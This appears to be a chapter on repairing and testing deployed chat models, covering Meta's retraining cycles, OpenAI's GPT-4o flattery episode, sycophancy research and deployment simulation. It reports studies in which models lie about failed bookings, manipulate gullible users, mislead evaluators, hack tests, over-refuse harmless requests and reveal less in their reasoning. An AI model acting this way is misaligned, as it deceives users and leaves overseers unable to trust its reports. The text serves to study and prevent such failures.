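Replaying old conversations with a new model before release can find failures as rare as one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). To find rarer failures, people have to write difficult prompts that provoke them.

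### Meta's monthly cycle

Nie and colleagues' work on Meta's AI characters provides the fullest public account of repeated repair. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team built 15 versions of the model, about one a month. It tested the first seven mostly inside the company and released the other eight after the public launch in July 2024. In each cycle, the team collected conversations with the latest version, selected and annotated a sample, updated the reward models, trained the next version, and tested it before release.

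The team deliberately made the sample different from the raw traffic. After removing private and unsafe material, it used embeddings to find and delete near-duplicates. It then adjusted the rest so that at least 10 per cent came from the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter, and no character took up too much of the data. It also balanced languages, regions, users' purposes, and the length and difficulty of conversations. The result is useful for training but unreliable for measuring how often failures occur. If a failure occurs in a thousand nearly identical conversations, deleting duplicates may leave only a handful, so a company should count failures in a random sample before removing duplicates.

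Annotators either judged the last response in a logged conversation or chatted with a character themselves and judged each reply. They ranked pairs of responses, answered questions about quality, and rewrote poor responses. Nie and colleagues changed the questions as new failures appeared, but they always asked whether the response was a false refusal (declining a harmless request) and whether it was templated (repeating a pattern found across many responses).

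The team could make repairs at each stage of training. The supervised fine-tuning data included examples collected to address particular failures. The team then ran a short round of DPO as a "small patch" for urgent safety and style problems. Because the pairs of answers DPO learns from don't have to come from the current model, such a patch is quick to prepare but less suited to large changes. Reinforcement learning came last and focused on making the characters more engaging.

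### Three repairs

Some users who wrote in Hindi got replies in English, or translations they hadn't asked for. The team added examples of these failures from live traffic to the fine-tuning and DPO data. It also found that its reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts, and collected more comparisons to correct this. Otherwise, reinforcement learning could have undone the repair. On a set of difficult test cases, replies in the wrong language fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent, and unrequested translations from 64.4 to 1.1 per cent.

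The model also sometimes repeated itself until it reached the maximum length. The team found prompts that produced very long responses, penalised long responses in reinforcement learning, and excluded the marker that ends a response from the DPO calculation. Nie and colleagues don't explain the exclusion, but DPO makes every part of a rejected answer less likely, including the marker, which may teach a model not to stop. The repetition became 57.8 per cent less common in live traffic.

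The third failure was the overuse of stock phrases, including "OMG" (4.14 per cent), "LOL" (3.3 per cent) and "mind blown" (3.2 per cent). An experiment with emojis helped explain such habits. The team hid all emojis from the reward model so it couldn't reward them, but the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The chat model was copying emojis from earlier turns of the conversations used as prompts. The team therefore wrote a program to remove or thin out stock phrases in both the training examples and those earlier turns, and repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60 per cent.

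The Hindi result, which looks by far the best, comes from cases chosen to be difficult, and the paper doesn't report how often Hindi speakers got English replies in ordinary use. The other two figures describe ordinary use. None of the three figures comes from an experiment that isolated the repair, and each version contained many other changes.

An improvement can look much larger on one test than on another. When staff and experts mildly challenged the characters, violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in version 2 to 5.8 per cent in version 8. On a broader set of conversations, violations fell only from about 27 to 16 per cent over all 15 versions.

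### The temporary rise in false refusals

False refusals rose before they fell. In conversations with internal testers, they peaked at more than 30 per cent in versions 5 and 6, then settled at around 20 per cent by version 15. On prompts from users, they fell from over 20 to under 5 per cent, with a temporary rise along the way. The team blames safety training that had made the model too cautious. Versions 5 and 6 came before the launch, so the public largely avoided the highest refusal rates.

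Emoji use followed a similar course, rising sharply in versions 11 and 12 before the team changed its annotation guidelines and data. Nie and colleagues call the process "self-correcting", but people made these corrections, and only for problems they were already measuring. Annotators routinely answered a question about false refusals, and a program counted emojis. An unmeasured failure could have grown from one version to the next without anyone noticing.

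### Why fresh data matters

Each repair changes which mistakes the model makes, so old logs gradually become less useful for finding the current model's mistakes. Nie and colleagues tested how much this matters by training two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, active users of the first model used the characters 10.6 per cent more than active users of the second, and people given the first model used them 1.6 per cent more regularly. The 10.6 per cent gain is larger than most of the gains from whole new versions.

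Reward models become outdated too. One that the team trained in September 2024 agreed with annotators about which response was better in 72.5 per cent of new examples from the same batch of logged conversations, but in only 57.2, 55.8 and 57.5 per cent of examples from the October, November and December batches. On conversations that annotators themselves had with the characters, its accuracy fell from 60.8 per cent to between 50.0 and 51.3 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

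Nearly all of the drop in accuracy appeared in the first new batch. This suggests the reward model had learned a lot that was specific to September, perhaps including the faults of that month's models or the habits of its annotators. Adding new batches to the training data restored the accuracy. The December reward model scored 74.2 per cent on the December batch and did just as well on September's, so the team didn't need to throw away the old data.

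To select from fresh prompts, the team had the model write several responses to each one and chose the prompts where the reward model's scores varied most. A wide spread means that the model can give a good answer but often doesn't, and reinforcement learning is most useful on such prompts. A more common method is to choose prompts with low scores, because the model seems to do badly on them. But long conversations got lower scores regardless of quality, so this method selected four times too many prompts from role-play and romantic chats.

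### Choosing the kind of repair

A company can repair a failure by changing the training examples, the reward, the system prompt or the product. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. The table uses the leap-year mistake as an example.

| Repair | Example | Speed | Reach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add correct date calculations | Usually weeks | All products that use the new version | Examples too similar to teach the general rule; losses on other tasks |
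| Reward | Score date answers with a calendar program | Usually weeks | As above, and it can remove the cause if the old reward produced the failure | New forms of reward hacking |
| System prompt | Tell the model to check for leap years | Hours | Only products with that prompt, while the instruction remains | Worse answers to unrelated requests |
| Product | Give the model a calendar tool | Hours to switch a feature off, longer to build one | Only that product | Software bugs, or the loss of something users liked |

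OpenAI used all four on a single stock-phrase failure. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. A later analysis traced the rise to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The reward meant to encourage that personality favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked.

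OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, the largest source of goblin mentions, in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data. But the habit had already spread beyond the personality, partly because OpenAI was reusing the model's responses as training examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool.

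Because instructions are quick to add, they are easy to add carelessly. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code, its programming agent, to write at most 25 words between actions and, in most cases, at most 100 words in a final response. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests then showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt and removes lines one at a time to measure their effects.

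In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster, and another product change had introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. To users, the model seemed to have got worse, and their complaints were at first hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. Training on new examples would not have fixed either problem. Anthropic eventually found the causes through detailed user reports, some of which included examples that staff could reproduce.

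A quick repair can limit the damage while a slower one is under way. When the April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous model on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. Restoring an old model is reliable because the company already knows how it behaves, but it discards every improvement in the update.

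Some failures need a product change because the model lacks information. A request may look harmless when the model can't see signs of distress in an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes giving the model short, temporary notes about such signs and training it to use them. In difficult tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's performance in giving safe responses improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

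## When users approve of a worse answer

A company can fix a failure only if someone notices it, and users don't always object to a worse answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. The company released it partly because people in a small trial had seemed to like it.

### The GPT-4o update

The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI had some reason to trust these ratings, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

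Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs ratings had probably contributed, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI has not published a comparison without the thumbs reward, so the ratings' contribution is likely but unproven.

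An example with invented numbers shows how changes that each pass a test alone can fail when combined. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores it 0.5 lower. If only one new signal is added, with a weight of 0.2, the primary reward keeps a weight of 0.8 and the honest answer still leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. If both are added at 0.2 each, the primary reward keeps only 0.6 and the honest answer trails by 0.02.

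Before the launch, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and no release test measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the good test results against the testers' unease, and it decided to launch the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a reported exchange in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not acceptable, and it withdrew the update.

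OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its fuller second account, on 2 May, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings.

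Later reports suggest that OpenAI kept learning from users but combined their approval with other measures. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, August 2025) said the company had "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), published three days later, reported that the router that chose which GPT-5 model would answer learned from both users' preferences and measured correctness.

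### Why approval and quality can separate

The general argument behind this episode has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Users reward answers that please them at the time.
2. Users can't always detect errors.
3. Training makes whatever goes with a high reward more common.
4. So some gains in approval are losses in quality.

Users are most likely to approve of pleasing answers in personal matters, where the truth may be unwelcome. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews a comparison in which 11 models protected the user's self-image an average of 45 percentage points more than people did. In 48 per cent of cases, the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The data that developers use to train reward models favoured this behaviour.

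Anthropic found a similar pattern in its 2026 study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. A classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Users are least likely to approve of a worse answer when only a correct one will satisfy them, as when a programmer needs code that runs.

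Users are more likely to miss errors when an answer takes more work to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge answers, with more pay for correct verdicts. Even before the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators accepted 41 to 47 per cent of wrong answers about a long passage when they had three minutes to check each one, and 30 per cent of wrong programs when they had ten.

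For undetected errors to make a model worse, the wrong answers must also be more pleasing or more persuasive than the right ones, because training favours neither if people rate them equally. The first two premises must therefore hold for the same request.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when training amplifies agreement with a user's false belief. Suppose the model agrees with probability *p* before training. In the notation used earlier for the standard objective, where a smaller β allows stronger optimisation, the change in that probability is

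$$\Delta p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the responses that agree with the user, and *m*₀ is the same average over the responses that correct the user. Agreement becomes more common when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀, and less common when *m*₁ is smaller.

Suppose a user writes, "I think it's three days, but I'm not sure," and the model agrees with this wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. If every agreeing answer earns 0.6, every correction earns 0.4, and β is 0.25, training raises agreement to 49 per cent. Swapping the two rewards lowers it to 16 per cent instead. With the original rewards, a model that starts at 1 per cent agreement reaches only 2.2 per cent, so training does much less harm to a model that almost always corrects the user.

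Training can increase sycophancy even when corrections get a higher average reward than agreement, because strong optimisation gives extra weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's answers agree with the user and the rest correct the user. Nine in ten agreeing answers get a reward of 0, one in ten is charming enough to get 2, and every correction gets 0.6. With β at 1, agreement falls to 28 per cent, but with β at 0.5, which makes optimisation stronger, it rises to 45 per cent. A company could therefore see less sycophancy in a lightly trained version, then get more of it by training harder on the same reward.

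Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

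The conclusion therefore holds as stated, for some gains but not all. Optimising for approval can make a model more honest on most factual questions and less honest on the rest. The net effect depends on how large the reward gaps are and what users ask. In this experiment the net effect was bad, since the models were more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

These reward models learned mostly from people judging answers in general. Users who rate answers to their own questions may be more biased, because an answer that shares their misconception will look correct to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that sycophancy is worst when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response. The newsletter Interconnects suggested the same after the GPT-4o update. If they are right, thumbs ratings are among the riskiest rewards a chat company can use,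 since the rater nearly always wrote the prompt.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are better at resisting sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were more sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reviews a comparison of 17 models in which larger size and training on reasoning strengthened resistance. In the same comparison, alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as people want, weakened resistance.

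### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on thumbs ratings could teach a model more harmful ways to win approval than sycophancy. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. Each round of training used conversations with the latest version of the model and needed only individual responses marked good or bad.

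In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to discourage the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted it to. It also learned to omit the drawbacks of harmful choices and to agree with extreme political views.

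Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with a small share of gullible users and gave the model a short description of each user's character. When 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others properly. It scored no differently from the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test that averaged over all users could easily miss the problem too.

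The obvious precautions worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even as 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on the public tests. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it stopped the model lying about successful bookings and left it steering people away from booking, which is harder to detect than lying.

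The experiment is now two years old, and its models are far behind current ones. It shows what training does if some users reward harmful answers and can be recognised from what they write, but not how many real users are like this. Later evidence from real users makes it more plausible that some reward harmful answers. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated Claude's riskier conversations more favourably than average, and GPT-4o had good results in A/B tests.

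### Answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary training on human judgement would unintentionally make wrong answers more convincing. They trained one 7B model to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. One reward for the reading task came from a model trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from general preferences in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. The programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because the evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

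Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers and ten students judged the programs, without knowing which version of the model had produced them.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts by evaluators | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
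| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. On the reading task, the trained model's fabricated evidence was more believable and its arguments more consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's usually failed the first. When Wen and colleagues trained on whether answers were actually correct instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

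*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the reading experiment. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The model being trained was given such a short extract that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. Under those conditions, it had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either, but those judges had other help.

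Training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent when Chandna and colleagues used a newer model, included the full passages and had the model reason before each answer. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but the newer model or the reasoning must also have mattered. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

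They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, whose setup cut off about a third of the problems. The programming result is therefore still the better evidence that training against a shallow check produces work that passes shallow checks. A tight limit on program length may have made the code harder to read. Carroll, who also co-led the study with simulated users, still thinks that training on user feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and distinguishes it from training on annotators' judgements.

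### Which remedies have published results

A company could delay ratings until users have acted on the advice. Someone who booked a hotel using the wrong answer "three" would have discovered the mistake. Delayed ratings would miss errors that users never discover, and people who have stopped using the product won't reply. They could also reward a model for keeping users from discovering its errors. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding outcomes over up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm, but their training was unstable, and they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. None of OpenAI's 2025 accounts of the sycophancy problem gives a result for delayed ratings.

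OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It reasons that people come back because ChatGPT is useful, but they might also come back because it always agrees with them. OpenAI also notes that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. The company has not reported whether models trained with this measure are less sycophantic.

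Adding a separate score for sycophancy or honesty is the approach with the clearest published results. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were less common from the main model than from GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward, because GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in other ways. If the test used the same kind of score as the training, it would also miss any flattery that the score overlooks. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) just after the GPT-4o episode had expected only small improvements from targeted fixes and thought a full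 solution would require larger changes to training.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5's reasoning model for situations like the failed booking. It disabled tools or set impossible tasks, and rewarded the model for reporting that it couldn't finish. When browsing tools were broken, 11 per cent of the model's responses were deceptive, compared with 61 per cent for its predecessor, o3. On coding tasks, the rate fell from 47 to 17 per cent. Because OpenAI had broken the tools itself, it knew that a claim of success was false, which a user often can't know.

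Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise fix, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is β log(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example where the reward was 0.6 for agreement and 0.4 for correction, the penalty is 0.2, the difference between the two. They proved that this fix changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not test it in training. It needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and falsehood, and it does not remove any sycophancy the model already had.

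A product can also change the model's input. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes evidence that models are less sycophantic when the user's statement is rephrased as a question, and that rephrasing works better than telling them not to be sycophantic. A company could automate the rephrasing without retraining the model.

*Expert review.* The clinicians' work on ChatGPT, described earlier, is a published example of expert review succeeding. But OpenAI overruled experts who had noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, so reviewers need the authority to stop a release. They also need a sample drawn from the kind of conversation where the problem occurs. For example, if emotional conversations are 1 per cent of traffic and 2 per cent of them contain harmful encouragement, a random thousand conversations from all traffic would contain 0.2 such cases on average,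 while a thousand emotional conversations would contain about 20. Reviewers need enough time too, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators missed many errors even though they were trying to find them.

Meta's live test gives some evidence for limiting the weight of approval, since the version with the lower weight on hearts lost less helpfulness, although it still said "bye" too often. In the invented GPT-4o example, a single signal that favours flattery reverses the ranking only when its weight exceeds 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5 per cent. Such a limit works only if the primary reward scores the same answers, which was not the case at Meta. The safe limit also varies by topic. If the primary reward scores honest relationship advice only 0.02 higher, a weight of 4 per cent on approval is enough to rank flattery first.

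## Testing an update before and after release

The GPT-4o update passed its release tests partly because none of them measured flattery. Fixed sets of test prompts often miss failures like this, since somebody has to think of a failure before writing prompts to test for it. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which tests a new model on a random sample of what people recently asked the old one.

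### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The company draws user messages at random from recent conversations and cuts each conversation off after that message. The new model then writes the next response. A language model checks every response for a fixed list of undesired behaviours, and an automated audit searches for misbehaviour that is not on the list. If 30 responses in 100,000 show a behaviour, the company forecasts the same rate after release. After release, the company runs the same language model check on real conversations to test the forecast.

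The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. It registered forecasts for 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4 and made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. According to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that actually occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

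The team recorded its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March, before the release. It then improved the simulation and recorded its final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The model had already been released by then, so the final forecasts came too late to inform that decision. After seeing the results, the team corrected two errors that had made the method look better than it was.

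The forecasts varied a lot in quality. The table gives five of the 20, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
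| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth.

Overall, OpenAI would have done about as well by assuming that nothing would change. In the category figures from Williams and colleagues, both methods have a median error of a factor of about 1.5, and their planned statistical test found no advantage for the simulation. But a company mostly wants to know about the behaviours that will change. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer than the no-change assumption for eight.

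The simulation also predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. Across three launches, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in seven. Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test couldn't detect a change.

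### What a replay can miss

OpenAI puts the method's limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The samples from the earlier models contained about 200,000 conversations each, so a failure that rare would appear once on average, with a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all. Discovering a new kind of failure requires more cases. For GPT-5.4's real traffic, the team assumed that its audit would notice any new behaviour appearing at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour must occur in about 1 in 35,000 responses to be nearly certain of appearing that often.

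The audit's one known success is calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. The team later ran the audit on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have caught it beforehand. This is weak evidence that the audit would catch a subtler failure, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only significant new misalignment that the team knew of in the ChatGPT traffic. The simulation's forecast of how common the behaviour would be in GPT-5.4 was also 21 times too low.

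A forecast can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model normally runs. To separate the two, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users' messages came from the right period, so any large gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that sampled responses differently from ChatGPT's, and has since fixed the problem. It also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, so recent conversations probably give better forecasts than older ones.

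Tools are harder to reproduce because files and search results change, and a company can't safely let an untested agent act on live systems. For coding agents, the team had another language model simulate the tools' replies. A judge shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The share rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original run, the code at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only network services. The team had repeatedly adjusted the simulator to fool this judge, so a different judge might still tell the runs apart.

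The method replaces only one response per conversation. The old model wrote all the earlier responses, and no user replies to the new one. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials, but the method could still miss flattery that builds up as a user responds to it. The study also left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had opted out of training. A company whose customers mostly upload documents would learn little from such a sample.

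Replays have a clear advantage over specially written tests, which models often recognise and may respond to differently. When GPT-5.2 had to classify conversations as tests or ordinary use, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests.

OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. In the GPT-5.4 study, graders read the model's reasoning to identify misaligned behaviour, and they counted a response as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicated that the model knew it was untrue. If OpenAI graded Astra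 in a similar way, some of the drop in flags could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning rather than behaving better.

Outside researchers can use public conversations instead of a company's logs. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. That is surprisingly good for conversations from 2023 and 2024, and a small company could start with WildChat before it has many users. But replaying WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64 per cent of the time, so it is a weak basis for choosing between similar candidates.

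### How large an A/B test has to be

A company needs an A/B test to learn how people will react to the new responses, because a replay can't show this. The rarer the reaction, the more responses the test needs. Han and colleagues published enough detail about their live test at Meta to repeat the calculation. Users gave hearts to 0.1 per cent of the baseline's responses. The two versions trained to attract hearts received 9.7 and 28 per cent more hearts, and each version answered a million prompts.

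The calculation compares the difference in heart rates with its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if Meta repeated the test:

$$z = \frac{p_t - p_c}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{N} + \frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{N}}$$

Here *p*<sub>c</sub> is the baseline's heart rate, *p*<sub>t</sub> is the new version's, and *N* is the number of prompts per version. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large only 5 per cent of the time.

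For the 28 per cent lift, the rates are 0.00128 and 0.001, so the difference is 0.00028. The standard error is 0.0000477, and *z* is 5.87. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for a test a hundredth of the size.

| Prompts per version | Lift | Hearts, baseline and new version | Standard error (percentage points) | *z* | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
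| 1,000,000 | 9.7% | 1,000 and 1,097 | 0.0046 | 2.12 | 3.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 28% | 1,000 and 1,280 | 0.0048 | 5.87 | About 4 in a billion |
| 10,000 | 28% | 10 and about 13 | 0.048 | 0.59 | 56% |

With 10,000 prompts per version, a 28 per cent lift amounts to about three extra hearts. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a fall of 66 per cent to a rise of 122 per cent, so the test couldn't distinguish a large improvement from a large decline. A company needs about 228,000 prompts per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 28 per cent lift, and about 1.75 million for a 9.7 per cent lift, so even Meta's test would have missed a true 9.7 per cent lift more than four times in ten.

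A smaller company can measure a more common signal. Suppose users express dissatisfaction in 12 per cent of conversations, as in the WildChat labels described earlier, and an update lowers this to 10.8 per cent. With 10,000 conversations per version, *z* is about 2.7, so the test would probably detect the change.

The calculation also assumes that prompts are independent, but Meta assigned users, not prompts, to the versions. Somebody who likes giving hearts may give several, so a million prompts are less informative than they would be if each came from a different user. If each user sends *m* prompts and the correlation between one user's reactions is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten prompts per user and a correlation of 0.05, *z* for the smaller lift drops from 2.12 to 1.76, which is no longer significant. For the larger lift, *z* would be 4.87, which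 is still clearly significant. Han and colleagues don't report the correlation, so their evidence for the 9.7 per cent lift is weaker than the published figure suggests.

Nie and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of Meta's AI characters by computing one total per user and measuring how those totals varied. The tests typically ran for a week, with 10 per cent of users on the new version and another 10 per cent on the old one. A week provides plenty of data but is too short to show whether people tire of a new style after a month.

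### Version 12 and its warning signs

Nie and colleagues also used reward models to compare each new version's responses with the previous version's, which takes far less time than a live test. The table shows the win rates from these comparisons alongside the results with users. Breadth measures how regularly people used the characters during the week, and depth measures how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all.

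| Version | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
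| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

As described earlier, the team optimised version 12 too far. Its depth fell slightly, with a confidence interval from −5.6 to −0.2 per cent, although a win rate above 70 per cent had suggested a large improvement. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards kinds of responses that the reward model had rarely been trained on and couldn't score reliably.

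Besides the 65 per cent limit, they set a target of about 60 per cent and began to treat a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning. The paper reports that versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, but version 14 reached 68.1 per cent on user conversations. Its figure was 64.0 per cent, just inside the limit, under another reward model that reads both responses together.

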